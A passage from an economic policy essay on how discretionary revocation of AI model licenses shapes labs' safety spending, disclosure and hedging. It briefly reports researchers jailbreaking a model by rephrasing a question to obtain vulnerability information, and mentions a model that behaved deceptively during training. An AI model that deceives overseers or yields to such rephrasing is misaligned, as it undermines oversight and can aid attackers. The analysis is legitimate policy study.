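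The result depends heavily on how hard it is to get the law passed. If the campaign cost 80, firms would need to offer only a little over 20. The calculation also covers only the people who might campaign. An accident with a powerful model could harm people in other countries, who have little say in American law, so labs need not offer them anything to prevent a campaign.

A voluntary scheme does not always have a serious threat behind it. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon, 2000) argued that governments may turn to voluntary agreements because political opposition has ruled out anything stronger. The June executive order looked like a possible example until Commerce sent its letter to Anthropic.

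The letter also changed whom the labs have to satisfy. Citizens who want a law need a majority in Congress, but Commerce can easily restrict a model by sending a letter. Labs should therefore make larger concessions than they would to forestall a law, but they will make them to officials, whose priorities may differ from the public's.

Some firms may even want stricter rules. Innes and Sam (2008) list several motives for voluntary pollution cuts, including encouraging a tighter standard that raises rivals' costs. A lab with unusually good safeguards might hope for the same result, and would then do more safety work than the minimum needed to avoid government intervention.

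### Harms larger than the firm

A lab can't lose more than it is worth, whatever the threat. Shavell (1986) analysed this limit in *The Judgment Proof Problem* for firms that must pay for accidents they cause. A firm with assets of $30,000 treats a possible bill for $100,000 the same way it would treat one for $30,000. In one of his examples, an electric company with assets of $100 million considers building a nuclear plant that could cause losses in the billions. The company may build the plant when it shouldn't, and then spend too little on safety.

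Suppose a lab is worth $100 billion and an accident with its model would do $2 trillion of harm. Safety work that cuts the chance of the accident from 2% to 1% is worth $20 billion to society. If the lab only has to pay damages after an accident, it will spend at most 1% of $100 billion, or $1 billion, on this work.

Revocation can create a stronger incentive because officials can act before an accident happens. Suppose they can check a lab's safety work in advance, and doing that work cuts the lab's chance of losing its $100 billion business from 15% to 5%. The lab will then spend up to $10 billion on it. Shavell found a similar advantage in negligence law, under which a firm that takes proper care owes nothing even if an accident happens. This strengthens the firm's incentive, because care removes its liability altogether instead of just making an accident less likely.

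Even so, $10 billion is only half of what the work is worth in this example. Officials could close the rest of the gap by making the lab's survival depend more on the work, but they would have to know which work to demand. Shavell made the same point about safety regulation in general, arguing that it is only as good as the regulator's ability to devise suitable requirements.

He also found that a firm takes less care the less it has to lose. A lab close to running out of money may therefore ignore a threat that would worry a profitable one, and a suspension that badly damages a lab can weaken the next threat against it. Criminal penalties can apply to people who would gamble with a company's assets, as Shavell noted. But the penalties Commerce threatened in June were for unlicensed access by foreigners, and would not punish an executive for neglecting safety in a model the government had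 allowed.

### Whether vague criteria make firms more careful

Some defenders of discretion would say that keeping the criteria secret is useful, because a firm that would go right up to a known limit may stay well back if it doesn't know where the limit is. Craswell and Calfee, in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, studied how such uncertainty affects compliance with laws that use words such as "reasonable", assuming that firms care only about expected profit.

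Uncertainty about how much safety spending officials require can make a lab spend more. Suppose a lab would lose $4 billion from a withdrawal, and officials will withdraw its model unless it has spent at least $500 million on safety. If the lab knows this, it spends $500 million. Now suppose it knows only that the requirement is between $200 million and $800 million, with every figure equally likely. Within that range, each extra $1 million lowers the chance of withdrawal by one in 600, which is worth about $6.7 million to the lab, so it spends $800 million.

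But the effect reverses if the criteria are too vague. If the requirement could be anything up to $5 billion, spending an extra $1 million lowers the chance of withdrawal by only one in 5,000. That reduction is worth $800,000 to the lab, less than the $1 million it would spend, so the lab spends nothing.

Labs will also stop investing in safety if they think it seldom determines whether they keep their licenses. If the range is still $200 million to $800 million but officials decide nine cases in ten on other grounds, safety work can cut the chance of withdrawal by at most ten percentage points, which is worth $400 million. The lab would have to spend $800 million to be sure of that reduction, and no smaller sum pays for itself either, so it spends nothing.

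Vagueness costs firms money even when it makes them more careful. Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, point out that more uncertainty may slightly raise or lower a firm's effort, but mainly reduces its profit, because officials are more likely to disapprove of whatever it does. They think this helps explain why large companies lobby for clear rules and will even accept less favourable ones to get them. Some of the extra care may also do little good. Anthropic's new filter, with its extra false alarms, could be an example of a lab leaving a wide margin because it doesn't know exactly where the limit is.

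The argument for keeping the criteria vague is strongest for cyberattacks. Labs know that officials care about this danger, because the classified benchmark measures it, and are mainly unsure how much protection is enough. They have much less reason to think that extra work on other dangers would affect a licensing decision at all, and keeping the criteria secret gives them no reason to do more of it.

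## When does the risk of revocation make a firm wait, hurry or hedge?

A lab that thinks a safety measure is worth its cost still has to choose when to pay for it. Officials may change their criteria, so a lab has some reason to wait before spending money to meet them. They may also withdraw permission, so a lab has some reason to release a model while it can. A lab that can't do much about either risk may prefer to spend on reducing the losses that revocation would cause.

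### What a lab gains by waiting

Economists who study "real options" argue that the older textbook rule, which has a firm invest whenever it expects an investment to bring in more than it costs, is often wrong when the cost is sunk. A financial option gives its holder the right to buy a share later at a fixed price. A firm that could invest but hasn't yet holds something similar. Pindyck describes an irreversible investment as "killing" this option, because the firm gives up the chance to learn more before it commits. Dixit and Pindyck (1994) wrote the first detailed book on the theory.

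Suppose a lab can spend 100 now on safety engineering tailored to today's criteria, such as a filter for the attacks that officials currently test. Next year, officials are equally likely to keep the criteria or change them. The work will then be worth 240 if they keep the criteria and nothing if they change them. The interest rate is 10%.

Spend now: −100 + (0.5 × 240)/1.1 ≈ 9

Wait a year: 0.5 × (240 − 100)/1.1 ≈ 64

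Spending now passes the textbook test, since 9 is greater than zero. But a lab that waits pays the 100 only if officials keep the criteria, which makes waiting better by about 55. The lab therefore spends now only if the protection it gets this year is worth more than that. For example, if the work cut this year's chance of losing a permission worth 600 by ten percentage points, the protection would be worth 60 and the lab would spend now.

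More generally, if the work costs C, officials have a chance p of changing the criteria, and the interest rate is r, waiting is better by

C × [1 − (1 − p)/(1 + r)]

The 240 from meeting next year's criteria doesn't appear in this formula because a lab that waits collects it too. Even if officials doubled it, the lab would be no keener to start early. Steadier criteria would help much more. With a 10% chance of a change, this year's protection would have to be worth only about 18 for the lab to start early. It would also help if the lab could recover some of its cost after a change. If it could recover half of the 100, the required value would fall from 55 to about 32.

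The incentive to wait can be large even without a sudden change in the rules. McDonald and Siegel (1986), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, studied projects whose costs and benefits drift at random. In their simulations, under reasonable conditions, a firm did best to wait until the benefits were twice the cost.

A regulated firm can also limit its exposure by choosing projects it can finish quickly. *Capital Investment Strategies under Uncertain Regulation* (Teisberg, 1993) models electric utilities whose plants take years to build and whose regulators may limit their profits and losses. The model offers an explanation for why utilities were delaying investment and choosing smaller plants that took less time to build. A lab in the same position might prefer a filter it can finish in weeks to a research programme that takes years.

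Waiting has this value only if the lab will know more later. In Stokey's *Wait-and-See Investment Options Under Policy Uncertainty*, firms stop investing while they wait for a single change in tax policy, then carry out the postponed projects in a temporary boom. The labs have no single decision to wait for, because Commerce could restore its controls on Anthropic in any year. If the risk is the same every year and the lab learns nothing new, it will face the same choice next year. It should then do the work now, or not at all if the work is unlikely to stay useful long enough to recover its cost.

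### Why a lab might hurry

Bohn and Deacon (1997), in *Ownership Risk, Investment, and the Use of Natural Resources*, showed that the risk of losing an investment acts like a higher interest rate. If an owner has a chance π of losing everything within the year, a benefit expected next year is worth only (1 − π)/(1 + r) of the same benefit today. When the risk runs evenly through the year, the two rates simply add up, and a benefit t years away is worth a fraction

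e^(−(r + π)t)

At 10% interest, a benefit that starts in three years is worth 74% of the same benefit starting now. If revocation risk adds 30% a year, that falls from 74% to 30%. (The earlier formula, which compounds once a year, gives 75% and 26%.) The lab then discounts future benefits as if its interest rate were 40%, which is particularly bad for safety research that takes years to produce results.

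By the same arithmetic, revocation risk can discourage a lab from delaying a launch. Suppose it can release a model now and earn 1 a year indefinitely, or do another year of safety work and then earn 1.2 a year because customers trust the model more. Without revocation risk, releasing now is worth 10 and delaying is worth 10.9, so the lab does the work. With a 30% risk, releasing now is worth 2.5 and delaying is worth 2.0, so the lab releases the model at once, even though the safety work would have improved it just as much.

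But this result assumes that the lab can lose its chance to sell the model while it is still preparing the launch. If the risk begins only on release, delaying costs a year's ordinary interest and is worth 2.7, so the lab does the safety work. Some risks exist before launch, since a sympathetic official can leave or the government can tighten the framework. Others arise only after release, such as when researchers find a way past a model's safeguards.

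The calculation also treats revocation as permanent, but the suspension in June lasted 18 days. If every revocation were that short, a 30% yearly risk would cost a lab on average about 1.5% of a year's sales, which gives it little reason to hurry. The risk would shorten a lab's horizon substantially only if the lab feared a much longer ban or a suspension at a particularly bad moment.

Research on taxes gives another reason to expect firms to hurry. In *Investment with Uncertain Tax Policy*, Hassett and Metcalf (1999) compared taxes that fluctuate continually with taxes that change in sudden jumps. With jumps, firms may invest sooner as uncertainty rises, because they have less to gain by delaying. A firm that can claim a generous tax credit today, for example, has good reason to invest before lawmakers abolish it. Their 1994 working paper points out that tax rates tend to stay the same for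 years and then change sharply, whereas prices move all the time.

A lab's permission can disappear as suddenly as a tax credit, but a firm can usually keep a credit it has already received, whereas a lab that releases its model promptly can still lose permission the next month. Hurrying benefits the lab only to the extent that it can secure gains that revocation won't take away, such as revenue it has already collected or customers who will stay for its next model. A lab may also hurry in the hope of winning so many users that officials hesitate to withdraw the model.

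The effect of an uncertain policy also depends on whether its burden is heavier when a firm is doing well or badly. Brusco and Glass found that firms' tax burdens tended to be lighter when their productivity was unexpectedly high, which encouraged investment about as much as a 1% subsidy. AI labs may face the opposite pattern, since the government aims its controls at the most capable models, which are often the ones a lab most wants to sell.

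### When safety work lowers the risk

The analysis so far assumes that the lab's safety work doesn't affect the risk of revocation. If it does, the incentive can reverse. A profit of 1 a year is worth 1/(r + π), where r is the interest rate and π is the annual risk of revocation. At 10% interest and 30% risk, that is 2.5. If safety work cuts the risk to 20%, the same profit is worth 3.3, so the lab would pay up to 0.83 of a year's profit for that work. It would even delay a launch by more than eight months to do the work, although it might lose its permission in the meantime.

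A 30% revocation risk can therefore make one lab rush and another take more care, depending on how much each lab's own safety work is assumed to reduce the risk (the gap between q0 and q1). If the risk comes mainly from politics, and excellent safety work would cut it only to 28%, the work is worth just 0.13 of a year's profit.

The overall level of risk also matters. The earlier condition, (q0 − q1) × L, treated the threatened loss L as fixed, but when a lab looks several years ahead, a high risk of revocation makes the permission less valuable, so the lab has less to lose. Suppose the lab faces an extra 30% yearly risk that it can't influence, so that safety work cuts the total from 60% to 50% instead of from 30% to 20%. The work still removes ten percentage points of risk, but its value to the lab falls from 0.83 of a year's profit to 0.24.

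Research on pollution supports a similar warning about harsh threats. *Pollution Abatement Investment when Environmental Regulation is Uncertain* (Farzin and Kort, 1998) models a firm that expects a pollution tax to rise and can buy equipment to reduce its emissions. A higher tax encourages the firm to buy the equipment only until the tax reaches a certain rate. One plausible reason is that a firm expecting to produce very little has little pollution to clean up. If so, a lab that expects very few sales of a model may also lose interest in making it safer.

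### A threat that Congress never carried out

Trade policy is a good test of how firms respond to a permission that a government can withdraw. From 1980 the United States charged China the low tariffs it offered most trading partners, but only for a year at a time. After the Tiananmen Square killings in 1989, the House of Representatives voted every year from 1990 to 2001 on whether to end the low tariffs. It voted to end them three times, but the Senate didn't follow. In October 2000 Congress approved permanent low tariffs on condition that China joined the World Trade Organization. The House still voted again the next summer, and the permanent tariffs didn't take effect until January 2002.

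The tariffs that Chinese firms paid barely changed, so economists could study the effect of ending the threat of higher ones. Handley and Limão reported in *Policy Uncertainty, Trade, and Welfare* (2017) that the average tariff in 2000 was 4% and would have risen to 31% if Congress had withdrawn China's status. The threatened increase varied widely between products. If the threat had held back trade, exports of the products facing the largest increases should have grown fastest once it ended.

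Handley and Limão compared 3,211 categories of goods between 2000 and 2005. Chinese exports to the United States grew by roughly a fifth more in the two-thirds of categories with the largest threatened tariff increases than in the rest. No similar difference appeared in Chinese exports to the European Union and Japan, or in American imports from Taiwan, which joined the World Trade Organization at about the same time but had never faced a yearly vote. The effect appeared only in industries where firms had to sink substantial costs to start exporting, as real options theory predicts.

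According to their model, exporters had behaved as if they faced a 13% chance each year of losing the low tariffs. Ending the threat explained over a third of the growth in exports. Before that, the threat had held exports back about as much as an extra 5% tariff would have, more than the tariff firms actually paid. About 70% of the effect came from the risk itself, and the rest from the lower tariffs that firms could expect on average. The 13% is the least certain of these figures, because it describes exporters' beliefs about something that never happened.

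*The Surprisingly Swift Decline of US Manufacturing Employment* (Pierce and Schott, 2016) examines how the same change affected American factory jobs. Employment fell by about 8% more in an industry where the threatened tariff increase had been large (the 75th percentile) than in one where it had been small (the 25th). Pierce and Schott found no such pattern in the European Union, which had given China the equivalent of permanent low tariffs in 1980.

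Companies' statements fit these results. In 1993, the chief executives of 340 firms, including General Motors, IBM and Boeing, complained to President Clinton that the yearly threat of withdrawal made investment in China too risky. A representative of the toymaker Mattel later told Congress that withdrawal was perhaps unlikely but would be "catastrophic", because toys would face a 70% tariff. Between October 2000 and April 2001, after Congress had approved the permanent tariffs, more than 80 companies announced plans to move production to China.

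These studies make it plausible that labs would postpone sunk spending because of a threat the government seldom or never carries out. But they measured trade and jobs, not safety. An exporter couldn't lower the risk by making better toys, because the votes concerned human rights and relations between two governments. The evidence therefore applies best to a lab that thinks its conduct has little influence on whether it keeps its license.

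### Forests and oil fields

Bohn and Deacon tested whether insecure owners use up natural resources faster. Using 3,225 yearly observations of countries, they estimated how investment varied with political conditions, such as the type of government and the frequency of revolutions. They used these estimates to build an index of how secure owners were in each country, then compared it with data on oil and forests. The table shows the difference associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in security.

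| Outcome | Difference in more secure countries |
|---|---|
| Total investment | 4.3 percentage points more of national output |
| Oil drilling | 46% more wells |
| Oil production from known reserves | 25% faster |
| Change in forest area over five years | 2.3 percentage points more favourable |

Insecure ownership sped up the felling of forests but slowed the extraction of oil. Cutting down trees takes little equipment, so an owner who may lose the land has good reason to cut them now. Oil needs exploration, pumps and pipelines, which an insecure owner is reluctant to pay for. Once the wells exist, the owner may have reason to pump faster instead. In Iran, Iraq and Oman, where ownership was unusually insecure and conditions changed often, Bohn and Deacon found that production rose when the risk increased.

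The published version, Deacon and Bohn (2000), also found that ownership security had an important effect on the use of both resources. But security varied mostly between countries and changed little within them, so other lasting differences between countries could explain part of the pattern. The effects on drilling and oil production were no longer statistically significant in estimates that allowed for such differences. The forest data covered only 71 countries and one five-year period, and a method less sensitive to extreme cases halved the estimated effect.

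A finished AI model is in some ways like a standing forest, because the lab has already paid for most of it and can start earning quickly. A long safety programme for the next model is more like an undeveloped oil field. If the comparison holds, revocation risk makes labs quicker to release finished models and slower to fund such programmes. But training the next model also takes a lot of upfront spending that the lab can't recover, so the same risk may make labs slower to develop more capable models. The net effect on safety would depend partly on whether labs cut training or safety work more.

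### How a lab can hedge

Hedging is spending that limits the loss from revocation without making the product safer. Suppose a lab would lose $4 billion if the government revoked its license. It can spend $500 million on safety work, $400 million on a hedge that halves the loss, or both. The table adds these costs to the lab's expected loss from revocation under two regulators discussed earlier, one who mostly rewards care and one who is more arbitrary.

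| What the lab buys | Total expected cost if safety work cuts the risk from 30% to 10% | Total expected cost if safety work cuts the risk from 50% to 45% |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $1.2 billion | $2.0 billion |
| Safety work | $0.9 billion | $2.3 billion |
| Hedge | $1.0 billion | $1.4 billion |
| Both | $1.1 billion | $1.8 billion |

The lab does best to buy only safety work if the regulator rewards care, and only the hedge if the regulator is arbitrary. Hedging can discourage safety work that would otherwise pay for itself. If the lab has already bought the hedge under the regulator who rewards care, adding safety work raises its total expected cost from $1.0 billion to $1.1 billion, because the hedge leaves it with only $2 billion to lose.

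A lab can hedge by selling several tiers of model, so that it can still sell the others if officials suspend the strongest. Commerce's June letter covered only two of Anthropic's models. Maintaining more models costs money, and the hedge fails if officials suspend the weaker tiers too.

A lab can also avoid needing permission to sell its strongest model by using it only internally, for example to write software or help develop the next model. Keeping a model from the public removes some opportunities for misuse, but it also gives outsiders fewer chances to discover the model's faults. The government can still restrict some internal use. The June letter applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees.

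Moving computing power, staff or development to another country may help if the threat comes from rules that apply only to activity in the United States. It offers less protection against export controls, which can apply to American technology abroad. Moving a data centre wouldn't have exempted Anthropic from an order that covered foreign users everywhere.

A lab can build up cash reserves or arrange credit to survive a suspension. It can also avoid large fixed commitments, for example by renting computing power for short periods instead of building its own data centres. Similarly, Spiegel (1996), in *The choice of technology and capital structure under rate regulation*, found that a regulated firm that expects the regulator to behave opportunistically chooses technology with lower fixed costs and higher running costs than would be best for society. This result depends on how regulators set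 prices, so it doesn't transfer directly to AI, but a lab that rents also has less sunk capital for a government to exploit.

Firms lobby more to lower the chance of revocation than to reduce the loss it would cause. American companies that relied on low tariffs on Chinese goods lobbied Congress to make them permanent, which would have removed the threat for everyone in the trade. A lab could lobby for published criteria and a right of appeal, or it could seek favourable treatment for itself. If lobbying cut its revocation risk from 30% to 20%, the lab would pay up to 0.83 of a year's profit for it, the same amount it would pay for safety work that had the same effect.

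## Which kinds of safety work does a discretionary regulator reward?

A lab that decides to spend $800 million on keeping its license still has to choose which work to fund. If officials reward only the work they can see, the threat of losing the license could raise total safety spending and still leave some dangers less well covered than before.

### When officials can check only part of the work

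Supporters of paying American teachers according to their pupils' test scores expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to stop promoting curiosity, creative thinking and good writing and concentrate on the basic skills tested. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) showed that the opponents could be right even if the tests measure basic skills perfectly.

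In their model, a worker divides effort between two tasks and the employer can measure only one. A higher reward for the measured task brings more of it, but may draw effort away from the other. The value to the employer of one more unit of measured work is then

B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂/C₂₂)

B₁ and B₂ are the values of an extra unit of measured and unmeasured work. C₁₂ and C₂₂ are how much harder the unmeasured work gets with each extra unit of measured and unmeasured work, respectively. The worker gives up C₁₂/C₂₂ units of unmeasured work for each extra unit of measured work.

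Suppose a lab spends an extra $1 million on a filter, which prevents $3 million of harm, but takes half of that money from alignment research, which prevents $8 million of harm for every $1 million spent. The net value is 3 − 0.5 × 8 = −1, a loss of $1 million. Officials who rewarded filters more strongly would then make things worse, even though the filters work.

Holmstrom and Milgrom used the same reasoning to explain why homeowners seldom offer builders a bonus for finishing on time, since it would draw attention away from careful work, which is hard to measure. If the job is worthless without that care, and the builder can freely shift attention between care and speed, the best contract pays a fixed sum with no bonus. Commercial buyers use such bonuses more often, probably because they can specify and check quality.

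This result holds only if the worker does some of the unmeasured task without being paid extra for it. Some labs do the equivalent when they fund alignment research out of conviction or concern about their own future models. A lab that does no such research has none to cut, so rewarding its filters improves safety without reducing alignment research. Rewarding filters may therefore distort safety work most at the most conscientious labs.

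Whether less visible safety work suffers also depends on where a lab finds the resources for more visible work. Anthropic moved staff to its safeguards team before launching Fable 5. If they came from product teams, the move took nothing from less visible safety work. A lab that can raise more money may expand both kinds of work, but experienced safety researchers are harder to find at short notice.

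Visible and less visible work can also support each other, in which case C₁₂ is negative. Alignment researchers may use tests built for officials to find where a model misbehaves, and a better understanding of how models work may make filters cheaper to build. If each extra $1 million spent on filters led the lab to do another $250,000 of alignment research, the net value in the example would rise to $5 million. Mutual support is most plausible for tools and knowledge that both teams use. The two kinds of work probably compete in the last weeks before a launch, when the same few people could do either job.

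A defender of discretion could answer that the problem is narrow measurement, and that officials free to use their judgement can look at a lab's whole safety programme. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, give this view some support. They warn that specific rules can encourage box-ticking, and recommend that regulators of frontier AI start mostly with broad principles. But they also want regulators and outside experts to supervise labs closely, and governments to build expertise urgently. The American system combines broad discretion with a narrow measure, the classified benchmark of cyber abilities, and an official with little time and no other test will probably rely on that benchmark.

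Even a broader review would depend heavily on what labs chose to show. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) points out that financial firms tend to game regulators' stress tests, and that AI firms might have considerable leeway to manipulate the information they share. A lab could then spend money making its alignment research look impressive.

### Why a lab might hide what it can do

A typist who works unusually fast soon gets more typing. When people who show that they can do more are asked for more, they hold back, which economists call the ratchet effect. *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1983; journal version 1985) is an analysis of when this happens.

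They modelled a planner who doesn't know whether a factory is highly productive. The planner sets payment terms for the first year, sees how much the factory produces, and then sets new terms for the second. If the factory has shown that it is highly productive, the new terms leave it no profit. A highly productive factory therefore compares the profit it would lose by holding back in the first year with the profit it would make in the second if the planner thought it less productive. It holds back if the second-year profit is clearly larger than the loss, and reveals its productivity if the loss is clearly larger. When the two amounts are close, it sometimes holds back and sometimes doesn't.

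A lab faces a similar choice if it can meet a stricter standard than officials expect. For example, officials might accept a filter that misses 5% of attacks when the lab could cheaply build one that misses 1%. Showing them the better filter would bring quicker approval, worth $50 million. But officials would then demand the same performance from every later model, which would cost the lab $80 million in today's money, so the lab does better to stop at 5%. Anthropic may likewise have shown officials how quickly a lab can respond when it built a filter during the June suspension.

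A regulator can reasonably ask more of a lab that can easily do more, but safety work is lost when labs hold it back because they expect the demand. A planner who could promise not to use what the first year revealed would do at least as well as one who couldn't. But Freixas and colleagues noted that turnover among planners makes such promises hard to believe. Without a promise, the planner may have to offer better terms in the first year. For an AI regulator, that could mean approving labs faster if they reveal what they can do.

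### Disclosing a model's dangers

Labs also know more than officials about what can go wrong with their models. A lab that discloses its model's dangers helps users and other researchers protect themselves, but it also gives the regulator grounds to act.

The usual reply is that a lab loses more if it conceals a flaw and is caught. Suppose a lab would lose $4 billion if officials withdrew its model, and disclosing a flaw creates a 20% chance that they will. Disclosure then costs the lab $800 million on average. If officials would certainly withdraw the model after discovering a concealed flaw, the lab should disclose whenever the chance of discovery is above 20%. If concealment also led to prosecution and lost customers, raising the total loss to $10 billion, the lab should disclose whenever that chance is above 8%.

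The reply is strongest for flaws that outsiders can find in a released model. Thousands of people try to break such models, so a lab can't expect to keep a weakness secret for long. The reply is weaker for problems that only the lab's own staff could notice, such as a model that behaved deceptively during training and then stopped, because a heavier penalty helps little when the chance of discovery is close to zero.

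A lab can also skip a test so that it has no bad result to hide. Officials can punish a lab for hiding a result more easily than for never running the test, especially if they haven't said which tests they expect. This problem particularly affects long-term alignment research, because much of its value comes from finding faults that nobody else has thought to look for.

Competition gives labs another reason to stay silent about dangers they find. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a lab that has solid evidence of a dangerous ability. A public warning lets defenders fix vulnerable software, but a rival may infer from it that the lab is ahead and speed up its own research. In the model, labs with a valuable lead lose most when rivals speed up, so they stay silent more often than other labs with the same evidence.

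In Ding's numerical example, 18% of advanced labs with such evidence publish a warning, compared with 28% of the others, and the rival speeds up after 61% of warnings. A larger reward for reporting raises the two shares to 33% and 50%, but the rival then speeds up after every warning, and the warnings go from slightly lowering the overall chance of an accident to raising it. If a confidential channel is added to the original example instead, the rival speeds up after only 8% of public warnings, and the reduction in accident risk grows more than sixfold.

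Ding's model has no regulator who can revoke a permission, so applying it to revocation requires inference. Fear of revocation would presumably reduce what a lab gains by reporting. If it halved that gain in the original example, the shares of labs that publish would also halve, to 9% and 14%. The chance of an accident would fall a little further, because the rival would speed up less often too. From a lower starting point, though, the loss of warnings would matter more. A confidential channel also offers less protection from a regulator than from a rival, because the officials who receive the report may also decide whether the model stays on the market.

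### When a rival reports the flaw

If a lab doesn't disclose a weakness in its model, another company may report it to the government. According to press accounts collected in *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026), Amazon's researchers tested Fable 5 in June, after its release, and got it to produce information about software vulnerabilities by rephrasing a question. Amazon took the finding to the White House, and the export controls followed. Some reports suggest that Amazon went to Anthropic first.

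Amazon had invested about $8 billion in Anthropic and committed up to $25 billion more, so it had a lot to lose. On a charitable reading, its researchers were alarmed and wanted the government to know. But Amazon also sells competing models through its cloud service and develops its own. David Linthicum, a cloud analyst, told Roytburg that Amazon "will view Anthropic as the enemy in many cases". Another analyst, Dion Hinchcliffe, said that Amazon was behind at the frontier, so a setback for the leader didn't hurt it much.

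An investment doesn't rule out a commercial motive. If a suspension cost a lab $4 billion, a company that owned 10% of the lab and also sold rival models would lose about $400 million on its shares. It would still come out ahead if customers who left the lab brought it $1 billion in extra profit. The same company might also be sincerely worried about the flaw. Nothing published about Amazon's report shows which motive Amazon had, and it may have had both.

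A rival's motive for reporting a flaw matters less if officials can check the report themselves. Even a self-interested rival can find a real danger, and it has the skill and money to look. Such reports make it riskier for a lab to hide a flaw, which gives it more reason to fix or disclose the flaw early.

The greater difficulty is that rivals can influence which flaws officials hear about. A rival gains most by reporting the market leader, and gains nothing by reporting a weakness that its own models share. If other models could find the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5, as Anthropic claimed, a careful official would have compared them before restricting one. Chris Wysopal, a co-founder of the security company Veracode, said that no useful model ever fully withstands attempts to break its safeguards, and that the normal response is to tell the developer and let it fix the flaw. If officials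 act on whichever flaw reaches them first, a lab's chance of losing its permission depends partly on how many powerful competitors it has.

Reports by rivals also push labs towards visible work, because a competitor can attack a released model's filters but can't examine research that the lab keeps to itself. A lab that fears such reports will strengthen its filters, but it may also become less willing to let partners that are also competitors study a model before launch. That could leave a weakness undiscovered until the public has the model.

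### Models of safety investment under regulation

Economists and computer scientists have recently built several formal models of how regulation affects AI safety work. None of the three described here includes a permission that officials can withdraw at their discretion, so applying their results to discretionary licensing also requires inference.

In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) studied one company that provides a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. The provider first decides how much safety training to do. It then bargains with each business over a fee, and the businesses decide how much training to add before competing for customers. Only the businesses pay for accidents, such as a chatbot giving bad legal advice.

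Competition generally makes the businesses invest more in safety than would maximise the whole industry's profit, because each one hopes to gain on the others. The provider may invest too little. Its work makes every customer's product safer, but it recovers only part of that value in fees. Tsoy compared three remedies:

- An audit that requires a minimum level of safety work from the provider never lowers the total. But the businesses cut back their own work as the provider does more, so a modest requirement may not raise the total either. A very strict one may drive the provider out of the market.
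- Higher fines for accidents increase safety investment but reduce profits, which could slow the adoption of AI.
- Subsidies increase both investment and profits, at the taxpayer's expense. They work best when they go to whichever side is doing the additional work.

These results assume perfect enforcement, and the model covers everyday errors, not catastrophes. It also measures safety work by the amount of training data, which an auditor can count, so it leaves out the problem that Holmstrom and Milgrom studied and applies mainly to visible work. For a frontier lab, the model suggests that the threat of revocation could make up for some of the value that the lab can't recover in fees, if officials judge the safety work accurately.

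*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) argues that a weak rule can even reduce safety. In its simplest model, a lab brings a general-purpose system up to some level of safety, and a specialist firm then improves it for a particular use, such as medical screening. The two firms share the revenue, which rises with the final level of safety. Each firm's costs rise with the square of the improvement it makes.

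The table applies their formulas to a case where the two sides split the revenue equally, each unit of safety brings in revenue of 1, and improving safety by x units costs x².

| Rule | Lab's improvement | Specialist's improvement | Final safety | Lab's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Minimum of 0.40 for the specialist only | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
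| Minimum of 0.50 for the lab and 1.00 for the specialist | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Without a minimum, the product would have reached 0.50. With a minimum of 0.40, the lab knows that the specialist must reach 0.40 whatever the lab does, so it stops doing safety work, leaves the specialist to pay for all of it, and makes slightly more money. Laufer and colleagues proved that, for any split of the revenue that gives both sides a share, some weak minimum has this effect.

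A rule that sets suitable minimums for both sides makes the product safer and leaves both better off. Each side would have liked the other to do more, but neither could trust the other to keep an agreement to do so until the rule made it binding.

Tsoy found no backfiring, and attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' simpler treatment of costs, bargaining and competition. In Tsoy's model, a minimum has no effect if it is below what the businesses would do anyway. Backfiring is therefore best treated as a possibility that depends on how the lab and its customers share the work. The backfiring result also doesn't describe the June order, which restricted the lab directly. It would be more relevant if officials relied on the "trusted partners" to prevent misuse, because a lab might then leave more of the work to the partners.

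The benefit of setting minimums for both sides depends on fixing them in advance. If officials could change either minimum after the lab had done its part, neither side could rely on the other's share of the work. Discretionary licensing may then lose much of the gain that Laufer and colleagues found, even if officials demand the right amount of safety when they make their decision.

Both of these models contain only one main AI developer. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs racing to develop AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable. Going faster improves its chance of winning the market but raises the risk of a catastrophe that would ruin all three. The labs finish in 18 months when they race, but would take 69 months under a common rule chosen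 to maximise their joint gains.

The 18 months and the accompanying 75% chance of catastrophe are assumptions Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The comparisons between policies are more informative than the figures. The common rule cuts the chance of catastrophe to about 4%. Making every lab devote 25% of its computing power to safety, instead of 5%, cuts it only to 54% if the labs keep racing. When a single lab slows down, its rivals only partly match it, so its restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds them all.

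In September 2026, six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. It sets no penalties and doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. Gan concludes that such audits may lower the risk but won't slow the race, because each lab gains as much from going faster as it did before.

The same reasoning suggests that a threat of revocation would slow the race only if the labs expected it to apply to any lab that moved too fast. Officials can see delay more easily than most other kinds of safety investment, but a lab that delays alone may lose customers to its rivals. If officials suspend one lab's license and leave comparable models on sale, its rivals can take its customers without having done any more safety work.

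## What happened in electricity and nuclear power?

In the United States, state commissions decide how much of an electricity company's spending its customers must pay for, often after the company has spent the money. The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can shut down a reactor it considers unsafe. The state commissions' power is a good test of how firms invest when a regulator may change the terms later. The NRC's power is closer to revoking permission for an AI model, and there is some evidence of how it affects safety.

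### When commissions refused to pay for finished plants

Many electricity companies are local monopolies, so a state commission sets their prices. The commission aims to cover the company's running costs, the gradual wear on its equipment and a return on the capital it has invested. If a company builds a plant for $1 billion and the commission allows a return of 8%, customers pay $80 million a year for that return. If the commission counts only $700 million of the cost, the company loses $24 million of the return every year and never recovers the other $300 million.

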